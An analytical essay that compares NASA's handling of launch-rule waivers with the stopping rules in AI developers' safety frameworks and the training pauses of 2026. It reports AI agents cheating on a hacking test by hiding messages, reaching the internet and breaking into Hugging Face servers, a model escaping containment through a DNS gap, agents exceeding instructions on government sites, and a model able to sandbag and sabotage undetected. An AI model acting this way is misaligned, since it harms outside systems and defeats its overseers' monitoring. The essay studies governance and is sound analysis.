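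The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger disaster as a case of misconduct, which she expected to find in NASA's rule violations. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts that she examined the three most controversial ones closely and found she had misread them. NASA's procedures allowed managers to waive requirements, and the managers had followed the procedures. Vaughan called the underlying process the normalisation of deviance. A group sees something its standards did not allow for, explains why it is tolerable this time, and uses that explanation as the standard for judging the next case, all without anyone having to break a rule or feel reckless. The commission was more critical and found that the waivers appeared to have come at the expense of flight safety. The two accounts mostly fit together, because the waiver procedure was itself part of what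 went wrong.

### Foam strikes and the demand for proof

Insulating foam covered the shuttle's external fuel tank. NASA's original specification prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the crew, because parts of the shuttle's heat shield were soft enough to mark with a thumbnail. After the first flight, in 1981, technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles damaged by debris. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with available images.

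If NASA managers recorded a problem as an "in-flight anomaly", someone had to resolve it, or prove that it did not threaten safety, before the next launch. This rule weakened in stages. In 1983 a 19-inch piece of foam came off a ramp where the tank attached to the shuttle. NASA recorded an anomaly and closed it after repairing the shuttle's tiles, without correcting the foam loss. In 1992 NASA first launched a shuttle with a foam anomaly still open. In October 2002 foam from the same ramp gouged a booster, and managers declined to record an anomaly. They told the tank's engineers to find the cause, but the deadline fell after the next launch and was later postponed until after Columbia's. Because there was no open anomaly, the rules did not require anyone to discuss the foam at Columbia's readiness review, and the review documents don't mention it.

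The managers' written rationale for flying stated that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights and, incorrectly, that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's safety office put the chance of no further loss from that area at 99 percent. The board reviewed the photographs, found two losses that NASA had missed, and calculated that the ramp shed foam on about one flight in ten. Part of the difficulty was that a launch team can't apply a limit to something it can't measure, and engineers had no approved way to examine the foam on a finished tank without damaging it, according to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*.

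Columbia launched on January 16, 2003. The next day, analysts reviewing the launch film saw a large piece of foam hit the left wing. Engineers classified the strike as "out-of-family", meaning outside previous experience, according to a case study by NASA (2011). The normal flight rules did not cover it. A team estimated the damage with Crater, a mathematical model designed for much smaller debris. The model predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles. The team discounted this result because the model usually overestimated damage, but no tests had shown that it did so for a piece this large.

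The engineers needed a picture of the wing, and the military had the equipment to take one. They and their colleagues made three requests. Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, began arranging a picture with the Defense Department, but Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, ordered the effort stopped. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the engineers had to prove there was a danger before managers would try to get the images. But the images were the most likely source of that proof. Columbia broke up on its way home on February 1, killing all seven crew members.

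Mulloy at least had a launch delay to weigh, but photographing Columbia would have taken little effort. NASA had done a similar check in 1988, when debris struck Atlantis and Mission Control had the crew inspect the heat shield with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. (Columbia carried no arm on its last flight.) In the managers' defence, foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, and a tile expert kept telling them that the damage would be a maintenance matter. The board criticised them for welcoming this opinion and seeking no others. It also described a rescue and repair effort that might have saved the crew, so a photograph could have helped.

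Michael Roberto, Richard Bohmer and Amy Edmondson, who study how organisations make decisions, used Columbia as their main example of an ambiguous threat, a sign that may or may not mean serious harm. In a 2006 article, summarised in CBS News' *Facing Ambiguous Threats*, they argue that people tend to play down such signs, partly by dismissing data that contradict their beliefs. They recommend rehearsing responses, running quick, cheap experiments, and holding a short period of intense inquiry in which nobody is penalised for a false alarm. Their best example comes from hospitals where nurses have a list of early signs that a patient's heart may be about to stop. A nurse who sees one calls a response team, which decides whether it matters. Some of these hospitals have seen far fewer cardiac arrests.

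The nurse does not have to prove that the patient is in danger, because the list only triggers an examination. A similar flight rule might have required photographs whenever debris above a certain size hit a wing. Managers could still have judged the damage harmless, but only after looking at it. After the accident, NASA had crews inspect the heat shield in orbit on every flight.

### The fuel sensors and the hydrogen limit

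Four sensors near the bottom of the shuttle's hydrogen tank detected whether they were wet or dry. As a backup, they would shut down the engines if a leak or another fault used up the fuel too soon. An engine that ran out of hydrogen could catch fire or explode. If two sensors wrongly read dry, the engines might shut down too early, and if three stuck on wet, the engines might run the tank empty. After Challenger, NASA required all four to work before launch.

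On July 13, 2005, a sensor fault stopped the countdown for the first shuttle flight since Columbia. Engineers could not find the cause, so they swapped the wiring of sensors 2 and 4 to learn more if the fault came back. Managers agreed to launch with three working sensors if the failure was in one of those two. "We have not changed the launch commit criteria," Hale said in Space.com's *Shuttle Discovery May Launch Even if Sensor Glitch Recurs*. "It is a deviation." The reasoning, according to a NASA case study (Ransom, 2012), was that a disaster would require both a separate fault that used up the fuel and the failure of three sensors. Each sensor had its own circuit, and sensors 1 and 2 used different connectors from sensors 3 and 4.

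All four sensors worked on July 26, and the shuttle flew without using the exception. In May 2006 NASA's control board again refused to relax the criterion (Bergin, 2006, *NASA solving its ECO problems*). The next month NASA waived it for one specific sensor failure on the coming flight, despite documented disagreement (Bergin, 2006, *Waiver issued in event of ECO sensor failure*). By December 2007 the criterion itself required only three of the four sensors, Spaceflight Now reported, although slides from NASA (2008) still listed four. An exception for one well-described fault seems to have become the ordinary rule in about two and a half years.

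On December 6, 2007, about 35 minutes after liquid hydrogen covered the sensors in another shuttle's tank, sensors 3 and 4 got stuck reading "wet". Both versions of the rule prohibited a launch. A third sensor failed while the team drained the tank, according to NASASpaceflight's *STS-122* (2007). NASA had called multiple failures "extremely remote" in its documents, Spaceflight Now noted, and no sensor had failed in flight since 1983. But the case for flying with three working sensors had depended on the sensors failing independently, and two that shared a connector had now failed together.

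NASA also relaxed the hydrogen limit for the Artemis rockets, but on better evidence. During the Artemis I campaign in 2022, it used the Shuttle's limit of 4 percent hydrogen in the space around the fuelling connection. That is about the lowest concentration at which hydrogen burns in ordinary air. But NASA blows other gas through this space to push the air out, and hydrogen can't burn without oxygen. Engineers tested this setup by adding hydrogen to see when it would ignite. *NASA has a new problem to fix before the next Artemis II countdown test* (2026) reports that the hydrogen did not ignite at 16 percent, and that NASA raised the limit to that level.

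AmericaSpace's *What Happened at Artemis-2 Wet Dress Rehearsal, and What is Next* (2026) reports that the leak ran at 12 to 14 percent while the team filled the tank during the February 2026 rehearsal. The old limit would have prohibited that, but the team still stopped fuelling when the reading reached 16 percent, the launch director said in Axios' *Fuel leak pushes NASA's Artemis II launch* (2026). The later spike ended the countdown and made NASA miss its February launch dates, which suggests that NASA had not simply changed the rule to suit a leaky rocket. However, if 16 percent was the highest concentration the engineers tried, the new limit leaves little room for a faulty reading.

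| | Fuel sensors, 2005 | Hydrogen limit, after Artemis I |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule | All four sensors work | At most 4% hydrogen |
| New rule | Three work, if the fault is in sensor 2 or 4 | At most 16% hydrogen |
| Evidence | Analysis of the circuits, with the cause of the fault unknown | An ignition test |
| Timing | Within 13 days, before the next launch attempt | Between flights more than three years apart |

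### Telling a revision from erosion

Engineers have good reasons to want waivers. They often set criteria cautiously to avoid a fresh analysis every time, as with the shuttle's cold-weather fuelling limits, so a reading slightly outside a limit may be safe. No rocket can carry a spare of every part, and a programme that never revised its criteria would seldom launch anything. NASA had wanted a backup for every critical system on the shuttle but could not provide one, and Mulloy told the commission that the shuttle had some 829 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy it. If NASA had strictly enforced its goal, the shuttle would never have flown, and enforcing the debris specification would have grounded it after one flight. Some people may think that would have been for the best, given how the programme went.

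After 829 waivers, one more alarms nobody. Rewriting a bad limit is usually better than waiving it repeatedly, because people can take the new limit seriously.

The hydrogen revision differs from the foam decisions mainly in its evidence. The ignition test could have given NASA a reason to keep the limit low. A record of safe flights keeps growing until the day of an accident, and the arguments from the 24 flights before Challenger was lost and from 112 flights with foam both relied on such a record. The sensor exception rested on an analysis of the circuits, which is better evidence than a record of safe flights, but the engineers didn't know what had caused the fault.

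They also had a rocket on the pad and a launch date two weeks away. When a change is urgent, it helps to keep it narrow and let it expire. The 2005 deviation was narrow enough, but NASA reused the idea for later flights until it no longer looked like an exception.

Who approves the change also matters. Mulloy both imposed the launch constraint and waived it, apparently without the next level of management knowing it existed. The sensor criterion at least went before a control board, and dissenters recorded their objections. A realistic fault should still be able to violate the revised rule, as the hydrogen leak did in February 2026 and the sensors did in 2007, whereas six flights in a row passed Mulloy's constraint. AI developers also revise their safety frameworks, and outsiders can ask the same questions about those changes.

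Tightening a limit requires much less evidence than loosening one. Thiokol's engineers proposed a 53°F minimum the night before Challenger's launch, based on a single cold flight, and could not say at what temperature the joint would fail. If they had been wrong, NASA would only have delayed the launch until a warmer day.

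## Stopping conditions in AI developers' safety frameworks

AI developers, like launch teams, write down in advance the conditions under which they must not proceed, and they revise those rules over time. Most of their frontier safety frameworks consist of if-then commitments, in which the "if" is a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability in a model.

When a model reaches a threshold that requires safeguards, the company can often continue training it while building them, and it breaks the rule only if it releases the model without them. Other thresholds prohibit further training or release until the company has met some condition.

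OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for stopping both release and development. A model with "High" capability would make an existing danger significantly worse. OpenAI may continue to develop such a model under tight security, but may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "Critical" capability would create an unprecedented kind of danger. OpenAI must "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified the safeguards and security controls the model needs.

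### OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and build working attacks on unknown security flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

If OpenAI tested a model on twenty well-protected programs and it broke into three, engineers could disagree about whether three is "many", or whether a web browser is a critical system. OpenAI describes the level in words, whereas the Artemis team had a numerical limit for hydrogen. To reduce this ambiguity, the company uses "indicative thresholds", scores on automated tests, chosen beforehand, that suggest a model may have reached the level.

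A high score starts a review. Staff compile the results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can determine whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for more evidence, such as attempts by outside experts to get the model to do dangerous work. It bases its finding on "holistic judgment" of the evidence. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then makes the final decision.

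Data monitoring committees similarly treat stopping boundaries as a prompt for deliberation, but their members come from outside the trial. By contrast, OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the company's Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can make a decision without the group, although the board can reverse it.

The restart condition is the weakest part of the rule. OpenAI must halt until it has *specified* adequate safeguards, which only means writing them down. The framework separately requires adequate safeguards to be in place during development, so a document alone would not be enough to resume. But nobody outside the company has to approve the standard for those safeguards, and in April 2025 OpenAI had written only the standard for High capability.

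OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But by August 2026 it was still rewriting the framework and thought that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have crossed the cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical definition. It said that safeguards at that level had to protect against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, and judged Astra's sufficient. It released the model two days later, as it announced in *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development to strengthen its protections, but it apparently decided how strong they had to be only when the model was nearly finished, which it could have avoided by writing the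 standard in 2025.

OpenAI described a more complete stopping rule outside the framework, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When automated monitors detect that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule has an observable trigger, a definite action, a deadline and named teams, and the default under uncertainty is to stop, as it was under the Shuttle's lightning criteria. A condition for restarting the activity is again missing.

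### Dangers without a threshold

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets Critical thresholds in only three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. To qualify for a threshold, a danger must be plausible, severe, new and measurable. The harm must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel it at once or could not prevent it once it began.

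OpenAI reserves its thresholds for disasters that would be sudden or irreparable, which excludes the slowly accumulating harms that clinical trials count. It therefore can't use a running count of injuries as the trigger and has to test what the model can do instead. Whether such tests are good proxies for harm is a hard question.

The requirement that a danger be measurable excludes more dangers. OpenAI may put those it cannot yet measure rigorously in "research categories", which it studies without setting a threshold for halting. In 2025 these categories included a model's tendency to underperform deliberately on safety tests and its ability to undermine the safeguards around it. OpenAI planned a response to each, but none was an automatic halt. For example, if a model hides its abilities, OpenAI might assume that they are greater than the test scores suggest.

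OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, saying that it did not meet the criteria and that the company would address political manipulation through its usage policies and misuse investigations. There is a good case for writing rules only where people can apply them, but this leaves the harms that are hardest to measure without a stopping rule.

A measurable threshold can also trigger late. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it lets OpenAI produce each new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for example in four weeks. OpenAI calls the second criterion a lagging indicator. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have built about three new generations before it had to halt under that criterion.

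### Three frameworks compared

Google DeepMind organises its framework around "critical capability levels", levels of ability at which a model could be seriously dangerous without further protection. In the version published in September 2025, DeepMind requires a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that reaches one of these levels. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also requires a safety case before large-scale internal use.

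The table compares that version with OpenAI's 2025 text and with version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model that could automate AI research, if competitors are well behind or have strong safety measures | Critical capability in weapons, cyberattacks or self-improvement | A model reaches a critical capability level |
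| Action | "delay AI development and deployment as needed" | "halt further development" | Withhold release, and in some cases large-scale internal use |
| Decision-maker | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse | A governance body within the company |
| Restart | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, safeguards that match competitors', or the loss of Anthropic's lead | OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards | The governance body accepts the safety case |

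All three companies' frameworks include the four parts, at least loosely. At each company, employees judge whether a model has met the trigger and decide whether work may resume. DeepMind's rule mainly sets preconditions for release. Of the three, only OpenAI's rule calls for halting development as soon as a model reaches a stated level of ability, regardless of what other companies are doing.

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both their computing power and its efficiency each year, a ninefold gain. At double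 the speed, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Version 3.4 also settled a case that the earlier wording had left open. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI systems doing research made up the difference, AI would account for half of the progress. Anthropic would still not consider the threshold crossed, because the existing trend might continue. The company revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and remarked that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

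Even if a model clearly crossed the threshold, Anthropic would not necessarily stop, because it commits to a delay only in the two situations involving competitors.

### Anthropic's withdrawn commitment

Anthropic's original commitment, published in September 2023, was stronger than its current one. The 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* summarises it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If its models became dangerous faster than it could put adequate safeguards in place, Anthropic would have to pause, even if no other company did.

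Anthropic's policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, because Anthropic did not yet know what safeguards such models would need. Its commitments were therefore least specific for the most dangerous models, as OpenAI's still were in 2025.

Anthropic loosened parts of the policy several times before it withdrew the commitment itself. In October 2024 it dropped the tests it had specified in advance and instead required its staff to show that a model was well short of each threshold. Staff therefore had to justify going ahead, as in a launch countdown, but the company no longer had to fix the test before it saw the model. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. According to Anthropic (2026), the latest round had been three days late, and the company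 thought the shorter interval led to rushed work. The same update removed a requirement for a sixfold safety margin between a tested model and the threshold, because the company's methods could not predict such margins with confidence.

In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew a commitment to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time it built models at the current one. In May, the month it first put its level 3 safeguards into effect, it narrowed the security standard for that level to no longer require protecting a model's weights from sophisticated insiders. It said that few employees could steal the weights, and that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. The changes to the tests, the interval, the margin and the security standard all made the policy easier to comply with, though each had a reason and the 2024 update also added a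 threshold for AI research.

Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, removed the unconditional commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous.** Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were unclear too.
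- **Governments had not acted.** Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to respond. Politicians had instead turned towards competitiveness and economic growth.
- **It might be unable to meet the higher standards alone.** The research organisation RAND had described the security needed to withstand the most capable states as "currently not possible", and thought that achieving it would probably take help from national security agencies.

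In the new policy, Anthropic added the argument that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Critics saw a broken promise, and they have a strong case. A commitment to pause whatever competitors do is easy to keep unless competitors carry on. By its own account, Anthropic also recognised when it wrote the original policy that the later safeguards would probably be hard or impossible for one company to achieve, and it hoped that governments would be helping by then. That help did not come, so the policy as written would have required Anthropic to pause once its models reached the levels at which those safeguards were required.

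In Anthropic's defence, it had described the policy as open to revision from the start, and it withdrew the commitment publicly. It considered keeping the wording and defining levels 4 and 5 so that they were easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. That would have been worse, because it would have hidden the change. The shuttle's booster managers, for example, kept a launch constraint formally in place but waived it six times, so people outside the project didn't know that it no longer prevented launches.

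The change seems less well supported than NASA's revision of its hydrogen limit, which rested on an ignition test. Anthropic gave three reasons to think that nobody can tell exactly when a model crosses the threshold, and that one company can't bear the consequences of stopping there. None of them is evidence that a model past the threshold would be less dangerous than the company had believed in 2023.

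The timing was also awkward. Anthropic had not reached the higher levels, so no pending decision depended on the rule when it changed. But two weeks earlier, on February 10, Anthropic had determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell short of a threshold for automating AI research, while admitting that this was becoming harder to establish and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

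### What replaced it

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ considerably. For models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to create new biological weapons, it recommends that developers protect against even well-funded and well-staffed attackers, which would probably require the fourth of RAND's five security levels. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as its existing AI Safety Level 3 safeguards to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on early detection. Anthropic therefore openly accepts that it may operate below the standard it considers adequate.

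Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. One goal was to develop an internal method of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic met that goal in October 2026, nearly three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic describes the goals as public targets rather than hard commitments, and missing one does not oblige it to delay a model, though the deadlines may well speed up the work.

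Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report in which it explains why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and decide what to do next. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. The reviewer may publish disagreements but, like a data monitoring committee, has no power to stop anything. The committee, however, gives its advice while the trial is running and bases it on a boundary that the sponsor accepted beforehand.

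In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. Version 3.4 goes slightly further and says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Both passages allow Anthropic to pause at its discretion, without a predefined rule. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive discussed the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also proposes principles for legislation.

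### How assessors have scored the frameworks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, published an assessment of twelve frameworks in December 2025. Its researchers drew 65 criteria from risk management in other safety-critical industries and scored how fully each company's written framework met them. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 52 percent.

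SaferAI found that nearly all the frameworks lacked clear thresholds for pausing, which it counted among the most serious gaps. The highest score any company received on halting development was 50 percent.

The 50 percent is a grade for wording, not an estimate of how often the top-scoring company would stop when it should. A developer could ignore an excellent rule or stop promptly without one. Still, the low marks fit the texts, since even OpenAI's plain instruction to halt did not include a standard for ending the halt.

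The scores for Anthropic and OpenAI are already out of date. Anthropic's policy in December 2025 still contained the commitment that the company withdrew in February 2026, and OpenAI announced the rewrite of its framework in August 2026.

### What governments require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, only partly requires AI companies to publish stopping rules and obey them. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks and take the results into account before releasing a model. A company that breaks its framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the law does not set conditions under which a developer must stop, and a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

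The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a real stopping condition. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires them to set criteria for acceptable risk. They may continue to develop, release or use a model only if its risks meet those criteria. Otherwise they must reduce the risks first and, where necessary, withhold the model or take it off the market. The weakness of this precondition rule is that each company proposes its own definition of "acceptable", though the European Commission can challenge it.

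OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both sets of requirements. Under this framework, OpenAI will not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until it has added enough protection. The document covers risks that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. It also restores manipulation as a category, although OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers to monitor models after release.

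OpenAI has designated a separate document as its framework under California law. For cyberattacks, that document's highest risk tier repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word, but omits the instruction to halt development. If OpenAI kept training a Critical model with no safeguards specified, it would plainly violate the Preparedness Framework, but it is less clear that it would violate the California document. Anthropic also keeps a separate framework for legal compliance, so whether a regulator can enforce a company's promise depends on which document contains it.

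The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported that the administration announced oversight deadlines in December: six companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Auditors could check whether a company had followed its stopping rule, but these deadlines do not by themselves require a company to have one.

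## AI development pauses in 2026 and what triggered them

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their training at least twice in 2026, and OpenAI also dropped a planned release. Most of these halts followed an accident, but a halt is event-triggered only if the company had written down beforehand that such an accident must stop the work. Intellia's gene-editing protocols, for example, specified in advance which liver results would require a pause. Without such a rule, a company that stops because an accident has alarmed it is making a choice, even if a sensible one.

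### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several released and unreleased models could attack software. In one test, ExploitGym, a model has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The models worked as agents, carrying out long series of steps by themselves. Each agent had its own virtual computer with no internet access, but it could install software through an internet-connected package manager that OpenAI hosted.

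OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents exploited this. They left one another messages in the package manager and made it send internet requests for them. One team at the company had noticed this in late May. On July 4 the agents' activity overloaded the package manager. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the package manager, which happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI resumed its tests. The agents were back on the internet on July 8, the day OpenAI finished the rebuild.

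Within days the agents had found login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and used them with previously unknown security flaws to run commands on dozens of its servers. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, investigated the incident and found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents already had the right flag, but they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

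A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to start stopping the tests, and the next day the company traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not been running it on the tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

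### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, which can include cheating.

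The halt was partial. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls after the two weeks, but held its largest reinforcement learning run until August 28, almost six weeks after the security alert. On September 1 it was still holding back some small experimental runs.

OpenAI has not cited a rule that required any of this. It had an incident response plan before July, but in late August it was still clarifying who could stop a run and who could approve restarting it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The breach did force a pause in a practical sense, because the agents had also taken control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. But a company can take a few days or a few months to repair a cluster, and OpenAI had to decide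 for itself how long a pause was enough.

OpenAI also had to decide what would permit a restart. It said in August that it wrote new security requirements in the weeks after the incident, then reviewed each piece of work to see whether it could safely resume. Some requirements were fairly specific. For example, breaking into one part of the system should no longer be enough to reach the internet. Writing them after the incident was reasonable, and NASA did the same with its rules on triggered lightning after Apollo 12. The drawback is that OpenAI was choosing the conditions for a restart while its largest training run waited.

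### Astra reaches the Critical level

A written rule did play a part in OpenAI's decision to pause work on its Astra model. On August 6, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, which was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter controls and a pause on all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the Preparedness Framework.

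OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold. But it named its new controls within a day and let work that already met them continue, so there was never the full halt that the framework's wording seems to require.

The evidence that Astra belonged at the Critical level was strong. OpenAI reported that by September 1 Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently, all in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

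OpenAI tested the safeguards by trying to trick Astra into helping with forbidden cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also simulated the conditions of the July incident to see whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing their task. Without the safeguards that released models have, Sol tried to in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none.

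Those are large improvements, but OpenAI did not name a refusal rate that would have delayed Astra's release. If the model had refused 80 percent of the time, outsiders could not say whether the company would have delayed it, and perhaps nobody inside the company could have said in July either.

The gap matters more because one safeguard had become less reliable. When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, it disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. If researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, added that Astra was unusually aware of being tested, so it might have behaved well to pass. OpenAI answered that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to hide, and that Astra otherwise broke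 safety restrictions less often than Sol. That is a fair answer, but a standard written beforehand could have specified how much harder to monitor a model can be before its good behaviour in tests is no longer strong evidence of safety.

### The September escape

OpenAI's new barriers failed 23 days after it restarted its largest run. On September 20, an internal research model was training in an environment that OpenAI had tried to keep offline. The model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to ask an outside chatbot a question.

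According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's incident report, the monitoring system's new alarm went off within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

If the alert was serious enough to fall under OpenAI's 30-minute rule from August, staff missed the deadline for pausing by about two hours. The alert came quickly, but staff failed to carry out the pause in time, which looks like the easiest part of a stopping rule on paper. A launch team would have tested its shutdown command before relying on it.

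On Friday, September 25, OpenAI paused training on its latest models again. In its incident report, OpenAI tied the pause to the DNS escape, but news reports connected it to a different set of incidents. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, noted that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case, agents had collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

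The September halt was broader than July's two-week pause in reinforcement learning. It covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI told reporters that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the decision to the company's own judgment. In its incident report, OpenAI was more specific and said it would first check that its fixes worked and complete another round of simulated attacks. It also abandoned the training run of the model that had escaped and planned to start a new run.

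The pause lasted four weeks. On October 23 OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, with no internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company set its strongest models to attack the new barriers. Their findings concerned escapes from hardened virtual computers, new routes to the internet and ways for agents on separate tasks to communicate. Like NASA's ignition test for hydrogen, this exercise could have produced a reason not to go ahead. The people who approved the July restart of the cybersecurity tests had much less evidence, because they didn't know what the agents had been doing.

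### GPT-6.1 Astra

Three days into the September pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model fell short on safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it had done poorly on alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more deceptive than earlier models and more inclined to overstep its instructions to finish a task. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers.

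The word "bar" suggests a standard that existed before the test, and some evidence supports this. By September 3, OpenAI had an alignment evaluation that could block models like Astra from internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that the company's stricter requirements are slowing releases. But the 2025 Preparedness Framework has no threshold for deception or for exceeding instructions, and Jain's explanation compares the model with its predecessors rather than with a score. It is unclear whether the bar was a number, or whether OpenAI set it before seeing the results.

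A rule that each new model must be at least as honest as the last would have been enough to stop GPT-6.1. It would also be easy to write down and fairly easy for an auditor to check. If OpenAI was in effect applying such a rule, the company would lose little by publishing it. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### Anthropic's two delays

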